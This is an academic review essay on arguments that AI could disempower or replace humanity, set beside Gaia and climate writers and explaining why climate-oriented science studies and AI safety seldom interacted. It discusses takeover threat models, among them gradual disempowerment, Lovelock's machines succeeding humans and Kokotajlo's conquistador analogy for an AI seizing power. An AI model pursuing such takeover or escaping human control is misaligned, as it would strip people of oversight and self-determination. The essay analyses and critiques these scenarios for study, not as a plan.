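Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could disempower humanity without a final attack. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these systems depend on human work and thought, though people seldom notice this dependence because they have never lived without it.

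In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. People can buy coffee because employers need their work and pay them for it. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Culture depends on people too, since an ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them.

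AI could remove each of these limits. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that hands them to faster machines, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind rivals that don't. AI systems could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed the people who believed it. Owners responding to ordinary incentives could together leave people with less and less influence, even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

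Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps on a state income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is rich by the usual measures, because machines use land and energy more profitably and people can no longer afford either. Taken far enough, this could end in extinction. MIRI's example of the horse fits this argument better than it fits MIRI's own. Nobody attacked the horses, but millions of people bought cars and tractors, and after a few decades there was little work left for horses.

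Governments might try to correct a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is their most original point, though they overstate it somewhat. Pensioners do not work, yet governments court them because they vote. But pensioners live in countries that need other people's labour, and nobody knows how long elections would protect a population that no part of the state needed.

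### A likeness to climate change

Kasirzadeh compares her hypothesis to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate. Much of the comparison holds. Just as no one motorist causes global warming, no one company disempowers humanity by replacing its staff with software. Both processes can also reinforce themselves. Warming thaws ground that releases methane, which causes more warming, and AI companies can spend their profits lobbying for rules that increase those profits.

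The comparison with climate change is weaker on thresholds. Climate scientists can estimate the temperature at which an ice sheet begins an irreversible decline, and they can track a single quantity, the concentration of carbon dioxide. Harms from AI, such as lost jobs and faked videos, have no common unit in which to add them up. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how hard laws have become to understand, but none of these measures would show how close a society was to the point of no return.

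Neither account of slow AI harm needs a villain, which makes both more realistic than a story about a wicked machine. The idea that anyone who holds back loses to competitors is close to what Stengers wrote about capitalism. Even without a villain, some people are more responsible than others. Latour objected to blaming "humanity" for emissions that came mostly from the rich, and the same objection applies more strongly to AI, because only a few companies build the most capable systems. That also makes AI easier to regulate at its source than carbon dioxide, which comes from almost everything people do.

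Gradual disempowerment differs from global warming because it directly reduces people's ability to respond. Warming can ruin a harvest or flood a city, but it does not in itself take away anyone's vote or make their work worthless. Gradual disempowerment consists of such losses, so the longer people wait, the less power they have to stop it.

### Whether slow harm must end in catastrophe

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of past societies. She answers that the modern world is far more closely connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as when COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world within months. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. Most economies recovered within a few years, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and supplies.

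In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts more broadly for treating people as onlookers. He argues that they include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that slows it. Yet people who feel threatened by a technology organise against it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Countries also differ, and the European Union may protect its workers better than the United States does. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and several different futures. He thinks the greatest upheaval could come from people's expectation of very powerful AI, before anyone has built it.

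Kulveit and colleagues had partly answered this a year earlier. They expect people may well notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, because the companies that gain from automation will also gain influence over politics and public opinion. A state with automated police could predict a protest and break it up. Countries that held back would fall behind those that did not, so different national policies would not protect people for long without an international agreement.

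The Luddites support Kulveit and colleagues' argument better than Jedlička's. The British government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Later generations of workers won higher wages and the vote, but in an economy that could not run without them. If AI makes most human work unnecessary, people who resist it will lack the advantage that eventually helped factory workers. Jedlička is still right that the outcome is open, because people could resist while employers and armies still need them.

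Even if resistance fails, the result might be only relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues would count that as an existential catastrophe too, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct its own future. Someone who could accept a comfortable life without much power will want to know how likely that comfort is to end. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways it could end, such as rising prices for land and energy, but don't estimate how likely these are.

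## Writers who considered the living Earth and machine intelligence together

In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock, who had proposed the Gaia hypothesis about half a century earlier, predicted that electronic beings would soon replace humans as the most intelligent life on Earth. He thought they would keep the planet habitable because they would need it to be habitable too, which gave a reason to hope that people who lost power to machines might still live comfortably. Others who have written about both the Earth system and AI are less sure that the machines would look after the planet, or that anyone should want them to.

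### A cool planet for machines

Lovelock called his electronic beings cyborgs, though he did not mean the usual mixture of flesh and machine. In his account, they descend from present AI systems, design and build themselves, and become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. His main reassurance, in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an adaptation from the book, is that "Gaia will keep the peace" between humans and machines because both need the living world to keep the Earth cool.

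Lovelock argues that intelligent machines would protect the living things that cool the Earth, because an overheated Earth would be as deadly to machines as to people. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, so something has to keep cooling the planet. Living things do much of this by taking carbon dioxide out of the air and locking it up in chalk and limestone. Bostrom expects the needs of such machines to set them against people, whereas Lovelock expects a shared need to make them partners.

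In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock explains that he first expected global warming to be catastrophic for humans, later thought they could manage it, and finally decided that the greatest danger was an accident on a planet that was already warm. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might kill so much life that the survivors could no longer remove enough carbon dioxide. He thought that if the Earth's average temperature, now about 15°C, reached 47°C, water vapour would trap ever more heat until the planet resembled Venus. He considered this very unlikely in the imaginable future.

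The 47°C figure is based partly on how much heat human bodies can stand. In the 1940s Lovelock and a colleague had orders to burn anaesthetised rabbits to find out how much heat skin could take, but burned themselves instead. A copper rod at 50°C caused a burn in one minute, while at lower temperatures they saw no burn after five. These limits don't apply to electronics, and some machines could work at temperatures that would kill every forest. Manufacturers make chips for cars that work at 125°C, and in 2016 NASA engineers ran simple silicon carbide circuits for three weeks at about 460°C in a chamber that reproduced conditions on the surface of Venus.

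Lovelock's better argument is that an ocean planet at such temperatures would soon lose its water. Research described in Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) gives this some support. One grass, with the help of a fungus, grows in geothermal ground at up to about 65°C. If that is the limit for land plants, the researchers conclude, complex life on land might last until the runaway heating begins. The Earth would then spend little time too hot for plants but still fit for machines. However, the Sun will take about another billion years to overwhelm life's ability to compensate, according to Discover. Machines do not need air, so they could move somewhere colder long before then.

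Machines might also cool the Earth without living things. Lovelock imagined huge transmitters at the poles that would broadcast energy into space, an idea that UnHerd's reviewer compared to a fever dream. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* adds that his cyborgs would probably use other kinds of geoengineering. Forests and plankton repair themselves, so machines might keep them for a long time. But Lovelock says only that the machines will need the organic world "initially at least", and each new way to cool the planet would reduce that need.

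Machines that depended on living things would not necessarily depend on people. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock said that humans serve the planet more through their intelligence than through their metabolism, but more intelligent machines would take over that service. Microbes and plants cool the planet, and did so for billions of years before humans, who now mostly add to the heat. Lovelock's argument therefore gives machines more reason to preserve plankton than to preserve people.

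The people who survived would not be free either. Lovelock hopes for "a peaceful retirement", but expects cyborgs to see humans much as humans see plants, and thinks they may exhibit live people as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. This is a comfortable form of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, and it would not last. He writes that the new epoch will mark the end of nearly four billion years of biological life, and that humans should feel proud as well as sad.

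Lovelock wants to prevent the catastrophe of Earth becoming uninhabitable, and he relies on AI to do it. He accepts human extinction as long as something more intelligent comes afterwards. Under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, this outcome might not be a catastrophe either, since intelligent life that began on Earth would continue in the machines. The machines' own need to avoid heat is not enough to guarantee that humans survive.

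### Gaia with sensors

In *Gaia 2.0*, published a year before *Novacene*, Lenton and Latour asked whether humans could regulate the Earth deliberately. No one directs Latour's Gaia, and for 3.5 billion years living things shaped the planet without foresight. Now that people are beginning to understand their effect on it, they can choose to act differently, through anything from personal habits to geoengineering. Lenton and Latour call this new state Gaia 2.0 and draw three lessons from the old Gaia about how to manage it.

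Lenton and Latour take the first lesson from autotrophs, organisms such as plants that build themselves from simple substances and a source of energy. Life as a whole does something similar, because it runs on sunlight and recycles nearly everything else. Industry digs up fuel and phosphate and dumps the waste, so they want engineers to turn one product's waste into the material for the next. They take the second lesson from networks of microbes, in which several species can do the same job, so the cycle continues if one disappears. An economy would likewise need spare capacity and no single centre of control.

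The third lesson, which they call heterarchy, is that the Earth regulates itself through different mechanisms at different speeds. Rock weathering counteracts temperature changes over hundreds of thousands of years. Over years to centuries, land and oceans absorb enough carbon dioxide to roughly halve the rate at which it builds up. Lenton and Latour conclude that Gaia is efficient at recycling but fairly crude at controlling the climate. People therefore can't count on it to correct their emissions in time.

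Lenton and Latour do not mention AI. They give computing a more modest role, in the models used to interpret sensor data. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they argue that nobody can know the best policy in advance, but people can get better at noticing and correcting mistakes. They compare politics to a blind person feeling the way with a white cane. Scientists, citizens, activists and politicians would together track how long societies take to react to environmental change, and anyone who tampered with the sensors or slowed the reaction would be doing wrong. This standard is useful because people can apply it without agreeing on much else. For example, a government would be doing wrong if it closed a monitoring station to avoid bad news.

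Lenton and Latour point out the plan's weakness themselves. Industrial societies already have "a flood of monitoring information", and people in power often ignore it. Better sensors, or AI systems to interpret their data, will not shorten a delay caused by an oil company's lobbying. They also ask whose finger is on the thermostat, and answer that Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, the Californian legislature and many others all have some control over it. Control over emissions is shared in this way, but a single powerful state could run a scheme to reflect sunlight. Like Lovelock, Lenton and Latour want to keep the Earth habitable, but they leave the regulating to people and use computers to warn them.

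### Planetary intelligence

In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) ask whether intelligence can belong to a whole planet as well as to the creatures on it. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates at the scale of the planet and becomes part of how its systems work. Their closest example is the international response to the hole in the ozone layer, though they call it only a beginning because individual people and governments still made the decisions.

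Frank and colleagues divide a planet's history into four stages. In an immature biosphere, like the early Earth's, life exists but has little effect on the air, water and rocks. In a mature biosphere, life changes all three, as when bacteria made oxygen abundant about 2.5 billion years ago. In an immature technosphere, a civilisation changes the planet without intending to, and they place humanity at this stage now. In a mature technosphere, the civilisation has deliberately changed its activities so that it and the biosphere can both last.

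A planet is intelligent in their sense if it has five properties. It behaves in ways that its parts do not. Information flows through its networks. That information has meaning for the system, as a trail of sugar does for a bacterium that can follow it. The parts adapt to one another and to the pattern they form together. The fifth property is that the system keeps producing the conditions it needs to continue, as a living cell does. Present civilisation lacks this last property because it damages the climate it depends on. By this measure, the Earth had more planetary intelligence when microbes and plants regulated it than it has had since the industrial revolution.

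Frank and colleagues use a formula from an earlier model to describe when a civilisation is in danger:

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

Here S is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, P is emissions per person, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the natural birth rate and ΔT is the warming the civilisation can tolerate. The top of the fraction is how fast a full-sized population heats the planet, and the bottom is the fastest heating it can tolerate. If γ is above 1, within a few generations the climate moves beyond what the civilisation can bear.

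One run of the model starts from the conditions of 1850. The crisis begins around the year 2800, and the population halves within three centuries. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since the real climate is already causing serious harm. The formula shows two ways out, since halving emissions per person halves γ, and so does doubling the warming that people can tolerate, for instance with hardier crops and better buildings.

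Frank and colleagues mention AI only briefly, as something that might connect knowledge of damage to the planet with decisions about what to do. They say a benevolent dictator would not count as planetary intelligence, because control would be in one place. A single superintelligent machine that managed the climate would fail the same test, however well it did the job. Their standard is stricter than Lovelock's, which is met if the planet stays cool.

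Frank and colleagues' standard is too weak in another respect. They ask "sustainability for whom?" and note that the people with most power to change the planet are seldom those most exposed to the results, but none of their five properties depends on the answer. A civilisation could keep its climate steady for a million years while a few people lived well and the rest had almost nothing. It might qualify as a mature technosphere, though Stengers would call it barbarism. The catastrophe they worry about is the collapse of a civilisation that has made its own planet hostile, and they tentatively see AI as part of the remedy.

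### Alignment in both directions

Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, gives computing a much larger role. In *Planetary Sapience*, he describes satellites, cables and data centres as a layer that the Earth has recently grown and can use to sense and think about itself. He borrows from the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem the idea that some technologies matter most for what they reveal. Microscopes, for example, permanently changed how people saw surfaces by revealing the microbes on them. Bratton thinks computing revealed climate change in the same way, and calls the knowledge of it "an epistemological accomplishment of planetary-scale computation."

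People knew enough to worry about global warming before they had computers, though computers have since made the projections far more detailed and reliable. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6°C. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar used weather records to show that warming had begun.

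Bratton concludes that humans, having altered the planet by accident, should now redesign it deliberately, which he calls terraforming the Earth. His programme includes geoengineering, automation and new forms of machine intelligence. It would also redirect computing from predicting each person's next impulse towards the long-term health of ecosystems. According to a review of one of his earlier books in boundary 2, he reverses Latour's dictum that there is no global, only local. Latour always asks which laboratory made a model of the globe, while Bratton treats every local device as part of one planetary machine.

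He criticised alignment in *After Alignment*, a lecture for Antikythera, the research programme he directs. He accepts alignment as a practical tactic but not as a guide to the long-term future of machine intelligence, because he thinks human wishes and self-images are a poor standard. He says popular writers on AI ethics complain that AI reflects human society too closely, including its biases. Popular writers on alignment fear that it departs too far from human values, so making AI more like people cannot address both concerns.

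Benjamin Bratton wants alignment to work in both directions, with AI adapting to what is wise in human culture and human culture adapting to what AI discovers. One Antikythera project, the Whole Earth Codec, imagines a worldwide network of AI that learns mainly from ecological data, with data about individuals making up a small part. Alignment would then depend on how well AI fits the wider living world as well as how well it serves any particular user.

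Bratton is right that people should sometimes change their minds because of what a machine finds, as they did after the microscope. But such findings correct beliefs about facts, and alignment researchers worry mostly about an AI's goals. A system could understand the climate correctly and still pursue something disastrous, and its understanding would make it more dangerous. People who want AI to protect ecosystems also want it to share their goal, so Bratton still faces the alignment problem, in a broader form.

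Bratton's proposal also has a political difficulty. In the same lecture he says that climate politics at its core tries to make scientific simulations "sovereign actors", so that models of the future govern the present. Governing in the name of a simulation would raise the same fear as governing in Gaia's name, which Latour warned against. Somebody would choose what the simulation measured and whose losses it counted. Bratton writes of the "enforcement of a shared future", but says little about how people could refuse such a future.

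He uses the term "existential risk" in his own sense. He is more interested in whether AI will reveal what humans really are than in whether it will kill everyone. But he also fears that intelligence, human or artificial, will go extinct on an Earth it has damaged. Opening a symposium at MIT, recorded in Antikythera's *Panel 1. Planetary*, he asked whether complex intelligence helps its bearers survive or is "ultimately self extinguishing". He sees AI as both a threat and a regulator, since it depends on mines, energy and military money but may also be the only thing able to manage the consequences.

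### Small worlds and large ones

The political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025) doubts that anyone can manage the consequences in this way. In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, he separates risk from uncertainty much as Knight did. He thinks people who expect to control nature and technology imagine a "small" world of risk but also live in a "large" world of uncertainty, and go wrong when they mistake the large world for the small one. He replaces "intervention" with "intravention" because people who change the climate or build AI are inside the process, and it changes them in return.

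Katzenstein contrasts two economists on climate change. William Nordhaus built precise models of what warming would cost, and Martin Weitzman warned against their precision. Weitzman worried about fat tails, where extreme outcomes are far more likely than on an ordinary bell curve. "It's not the median values that are gonna kill us," he said. Katzenstein adds that there are also events beyond the tails that nobody has imagined, and these have no probability distribution at all.

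Katzenstein argues that the difficulty of prediction starts earlier with AI, because predicting a future technology requires knowing how it works, and people who knew that could probably build it straight away. He expects AI to change how humans use language, and thinks it may one day produce conscious beings "next to and perhaps above" them. He also wrote that AI had so far helped mainly with narrow tasks. That description was soon out of date, which lends some support to his point about prediction.

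Katzenstein considers several catastrophes, including the collapse of civilisation, human extinction and the loss of habitable places, which he says is already happening to the poor, the sick, the very young and the very old. He treats AI as a possible threat whose size nobody can know, not as a regulator of the Earth.

Treating the two dangers together helps rebut anyone who offers a single confident figure for either, but it hides how different they are. Katzenstein himself quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who says she knows exactly which physical laws each air molecule must obey, but that human beings have no equivalent. Advanced AI has no equivalent laws either, which is one reason Ord's estimates for the two dangers rest on such different evidence.

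Katzenstein calls for "epistemological modesty", which is sensible, but a government cannot use it to decide whether to go ahead with a project. He is more specific about geoengineering, where he favours small experiments in which people work with nature and adjust as they learn. This approach suits geothermal energy, one of his examples, because a failed well does limited damage and engineers can try again elsewhere. With AI, it works only as long as people can still switch off a system that goes wrong.

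## Why climate-oriented science studies and AI safety rarely met

Few writers besides Katzenstein and Bratton discussed the Earth and AI together. Climate-oriented STS and AI safety both grew quickly after 2009, sometimes in the same universities, and both produced a large literature on catastrophe, but researchers in the two fields seldom worked together. Several studies give an idea of how rare such collaboration was, although they measured neighbouring fields.

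### How little contact there was

In 2018 Hecker, who approached existential-risk studies from political theory, found the field "curiously isolated within the wider academic world". Its researchers took methods from many disciplines, but hardly anyone outside the field discussed their work. He knew of only two scholars in political science who had referred to it. Both worked on international relations and mentioned it in passing while discussing the Anthropocene.

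Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied who writes papers together in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms such as bias. They used 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between them. Sociologists of climate science probably have even fewer links to AI safety researchers because, unlike AI ethics researchers, they mostly don't attend the same conferences.

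Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases for papers on AI as an existential risk. They found 233 and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that barely dealt with the subject. Almost none of the 81 discussed the chips, investment, institutions or politics that advanced AI would depend on, and few drew on the humanities or social sciences. One exception compared capitalism to an AI that had already escaped control, an idea close to Stengers's.

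The sample leaves out the forum posts, reports and books where much AI safety work is published. Forecasters writing there count chips and power stations in great detail, so the finding is too harsh on the field as a whole. But they do this to predict how fast AI will improve, and they rarely consider the people who live near the power stations.

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an epistemic culture, an STS term for the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Someone could learn the field on a forum, win an essay prize and find a job through its career advisers without meeting a sociologist.

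A few links did exist. One was Timothy Lenton, who co-wrote *Gaia 2.0* with Latour and *Climate Endgame* with Luke Kemp of Cambridge's existential-risk centre. But Lenton is an Earth-system scientist, and both papers are about the climate.

### Timing

Latour died on 9 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If bad timing kept the fields apart, we would expect Latour to have had little chance to hear about the danger from AI, and his colleagues to have taken it up soon after his death.

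Latour had plenty of chances to discuss AI risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, and Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" that year, before Latour published *Facing Gaia*, *Down to Earth* and *After Lockdown*. Also in 2014, the Brazilian philosopher Danowski and anthropologist Viveiros de Castro published a survey of how people imagine the end of the world. Latour wrote the foreword to the English edition, *The Ends of the World* (Danowski and Viveiros de Castro, 2017). The book lists a deadly virus, a volcanic explosion, a collision in space, a solar storm and nuclear war as ways in which people picture a sudden extinction, but not hostile machines. Latour's death also doesn't explain anything about Stengers, who outlived him and gave a long interview published as Ravet's *Désenvoûter les savoirs, soutenir la vie* (2022).

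His colleagues' behaviour fits the explanation better. From 2023, STS scholars wrote about AI and extinction far more often, but mostly to criticise the people who warned of it. The release of ChatGPT explains their new interest in the subject but not their disagreement with those warnings.

### Donors and institutions

Hecker names Musk, Bill Gates, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Skype founder Jaan Tallinn among the supporters of existential-risk research. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 for research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, promised about £13.3 million to Bostrom's Oxford institute and its researchers in 2018. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2023 that the foundation had spent about $336 million on AI safety.

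Scholars on the other side had less funding, and a larger share of it was public. Latour's large project on modes of existence had a European Research Council grant of a type normally capped at 2.5 million euros. Brazil's Ministry of Culture supported Danowski and Viveiros de Castro's book. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 to study AI's present harms, with 3.7 million dollars from charitable foundations.

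These figures show that neither side needed the other's donors. Showing that donors kept the fields apart would require cases in which researchers avoided a subject for fear of losing money. Cremer and Kemp, who criticised existential-risk studies from inside its Oxford and Cambridge institutes, provide part of such a case. When their paper came out in 2021, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people had argued over whether she and Kemp should publish it, and whether funders would turn against them and their institutes. Her account is evidence of pressure, but the two still published the paper.

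Sharing a donor did not bring the fields together either. From 2005 the technology writer James Martin funded two new institutes at Oxford, one run by Bostrom and the other by the anthropologist Steve Rayner, who wrote about climate policy. The institutes were neighbours for more than a decade, but neither became known for work with the other.

The way donors chose causes probably had more influence. Effective altruists ask how large a problem is, how much a donation could do about it and how neglected it is. Governments and companies already spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on climate change, while AI safety had a tiny budget. Many donors therefore concluded that their money would do more good in AI safety. A researcher who followed the same logic had little reason to read sociologists of the climate, because climate change already looked well funded.

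### Estimates and case studies

STS researchers usually follow one controversy closely and distrust figures that have become detached from the people who produced them. Bareis and colleagues complain that papers on AI risk are full of probabilities and dates. They borrow the phrase "technologies of distance" for such numbers, which look objective and make their users look like experts. AI safety researchers are more likely to think that someone who declines to give a number has a guess but isn't stating it.

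This difference was probably not the main obstacle, because the fields rarely met even where one worked in the other's style. AI safety has never consisted only of estimates. Yudkowsky dislikes them, and Kasirzadeh argues from scenarios and institutions, as do Kulveit and colleagues. AI safety researchers have also borrowed case studies. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks used the *Challenger* disaster and the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are unavoidable in systems whose parts are complex and tightly connected. Perrow had built the theory from cases such as the reactor accident at Three Mile Island.

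AI safety researchers accepted case studies when engineers could learn from them how organisations fail. Latour and Stengers wrote instead about why people who know of a danger do so little about it. The researchers had less use for this work while they hoped to solve the safety problem inside a few laboratories.

Many researchers in science and technology studies (STS) follow the principle of symmetry, which means that they explain true and false beliefs in the same way. They can therefore describe how the fear of AI spread without deciding whether it is justified. This also made STS less useful to AI safety researchers, who mainly want to know whether the fear is justified.

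### Warnings read as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype. Such critics believe a company's promises about its product but describe the results as horrors. The company benefits because even its opponents say its product will change everything, and the critic gets attention and perhaps a grant. Vinsel was partly scolding his own profession, whose members had won grants to study the consequences of one supposedly revolutionary technology after another.

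Other scholars read the warnings of extinction in a similar way. In *Bringing back friction* (2025), Helga Nowotny, a leading STS scholar, remarks that large technology companies warn of existential risk while pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. She thinks the real danger is that AI will replace what people do instead of adding to it. In France, a 2025 essay in *La Vie des idées* treats the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest systems as part of a mythology, and notes that the philosopher Gilbert Simondon was already criticising such ideas about machines in the 1960s.

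The suspicion has some basis, since Musk signed the letter in the same month that he set up his own AI company. Advertising may explain why some executives talk about extinction, but if it were the main motive, the warnings would come mostly from people who gain by them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop AI development altogether. Advertising also doesn't explain why OpenAI opposed a Californian safety bill in 2024.

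Knowing who funded a warning doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Exxon had strong reasons to play down global warming, yet its own scientists forecast it well. STS scholars who defend climate science may ask who paid for it, but they also judge it by its network of measurements. They could treat claims about AI the same way. They might well find the evidence thinner, but they would then be criticising the evidence rather than its funding.

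In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher from Belgrade, responds to Bostrom's argument itself. He sees no reason why a program built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's argument needs only a machine that seeks control as a means to some other goal, so Grba's objection does not refute it.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev (2025) compare three texts about AI: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. They draw on the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff's concept of sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared visions of a desirable future that institutions support and act on. MIRI expects extinction, Andreessen expects abundance, and DAIR expects existing injustice to deepen. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three treat the future as nearly fixed unless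 people adopt the proposed remedy, which is a worldwide off switch for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and research led by the communities it affects for DAIR. They think this narrows the choices that governments consider.

One text cannot represent a whole camp, and the comparison stretches the word "deterministic", because MIRI predicts catastrophe only if someone builds a superintelligence, which it wants governments to prevent. Oldenburg and Papyshev also concede that they cannot say how such ideas reach policymakers. Their most useful observation is that DAIR treats a refusal to build something as a legitimate result of research. Stengers valued the refusal of GM crops for similar reasons, and MIRI also wants a refusal, though of a very different kind.

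Bareis and colleagues go further and write that the story of catastrophic AI is already "creating political lock-in effects". They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech in September 2023, and that the Californian bill was based on the same fear. These examples show influence but hardly lock-in, since California's governor vetoed the bill. In January 2025 Donald Trump also cancelled his predecessor's order on AI, whose computing-power threshold Oldenburg and Papyshev cite as another example. Bareis and colleagues also name Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk into American policy, although he attacks the idea in his manifesto.

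### Mines and power stations

In the first chapter of *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford visits a lithium mine in Nevada. She treats AI as an extractive industry that depends on minerals, electricity, badly paid labour and data taken from people. In 2016 she had already argued in *The New York Times* that talk of an existential threat distracted from problems such as biased software. For a scholar who came to AI from this direction, the obvious link with the climate was AI's use of fuel and water rather than the risk of extinction.

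Data centres use a growing amount of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. An AI safety researcher can accept this estimate and still think the environmental harm minor compared with the death of everyone. The AI safety literature instead discusses electricity as a limit on how much computing a developer can do.

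This explains why critics of AI's material harms and AI safety researchers rarely engaged with each other's arguments, but it does not show that this was unavoidable. Crawford's evidence about mines has no bearing on whether a future AI system could escape control. The two concerns do compete for attention, and each side has often presented its own concern as the real one.

### Peoples whose world has already ended

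The deepest disagreement was about the word "humanity". McKenzie Wark writes in *Eduardo Viveiros de Castro*, a summary published by Verso Books, that war and disease killed more than nine in ten of the indigenous people of South America during the conquest of the Americas. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro call the survivors, who carried on in a different world, "veritable end-of-the-world experts". On this view, people who speak of a coming end of the world have overlooked those who have lived after one for five centuries.

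In *Is There Any World to Come?*, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro (2015) contrast Amazonian myths with the idea of the Singularity, the moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. The Yawanawa of the western Amazon tell of a time when only people existed. In many such myths, some of these first people turned into jaguars, rivers and stars, and today's humans are the ones who did not change. Animals are therefore other peoples, with whom humans have to negotiate. In the myths, the all-human world is in the past, and rituals help to keep the present world from dissolving back into it. Believers in the Singularity expect humans to absorb the world in the future, and they want to speed up the change.

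Peterson (2018), in *Humans and Terrans at the Ends of the World*, reports that Danowski and Viveiros de Castro class the Singularity with the Breakthrough Institute's plans, as visions of humans who have freed themselves from the world. If people's descendants left their bodies and the Earth behind, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro would count it as one more end of the world, whereas Bostrom would count it as a success.

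They adopt Latour's division between Humans and the Earthbound, whom they call Terrans. Michael Peterson doubts that a new division is a good way to fix the old one between humans and nature. He adds that teaching people to find the Terran in themselves is too slow for an urgent crisis. Wark finds no account in the book of technology's role between people and the rest of nature. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the book to AI.

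*Calamity Theory* (Woods and Schuster, 2021) applies this kind of criticism directly to Bostrom. Joshua Schuster had studied animal extinction for years before he came across Bostrom's work, and Derek Woods works partly in STS. They explained their case on The Good Robot podcast, in the episode *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes machines and leaves out most animals. His definition also leaves out genocide, since other people survive and intelligence continues. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that even the worst past disasters, smallpox among them, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

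Schuster and Woods also point out that people have never aligned their values with one another, let alone with those of animals, so it is unclear which values a machine should share. Schuster described a lecture in which an existential-risk scholar proposed setting off volcanoes to cool the planet but did not mention asking the people who live beside them. Schuster and Woods argue that the dangers such scholars study look different once the people exposed to a remedy have a say in it. They are less careful with the field's numbers. Woods said that some give AI a one-in-six chance of causing human extinction, but Ord gave that figure for all dangers combined.

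One strong reply from existential-risk researchers is that past destruction does not make extinction less bad. Extinction would also kill every people that survived colonisation, along with their languages and claims to land. The historian Thomas Moynihan, who wrote a history of the idea of human extinction, separates that idea from older stories about the end of the world. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he says he found hundreds of books on the history of the apocalypse and none on that of human extinction. Extinction would leave nobody, whereas a last judgement leaves someone to be judged and a conquered people may leave descendants who remember it.

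The reply is right about how bad extinction would be, and a field that studies extinction needs a word for it that excludes genocide. But Bostrom also judged how much past catastrophes matter when he wrote that they had not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. The loss of a people is as permanent as any other loss. "Humanity" recovers only because other peoples' descendants replace those who were lost, so those who measure harm by humanity's potential can treat the destruction of almost any single people as a setback.

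AI safety researchers have also drawn on the conquest of the Americas. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo studied how Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro defeated empires with a few hundred soldiers each. He concluded that a small advantage in technology and experience, together with local allies, might be enough for an AI to take over. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro studied the same history to learn how people live after they have been defeated.

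### What AI safety researchers wanted from their critics

AI safety researchers did not read further because they were looking for estimates of the danger or ways to reduce it, and most critics offered neither. The *Nature* editorial that Huw Price answered, for example, dismissed the danger without estimating it.

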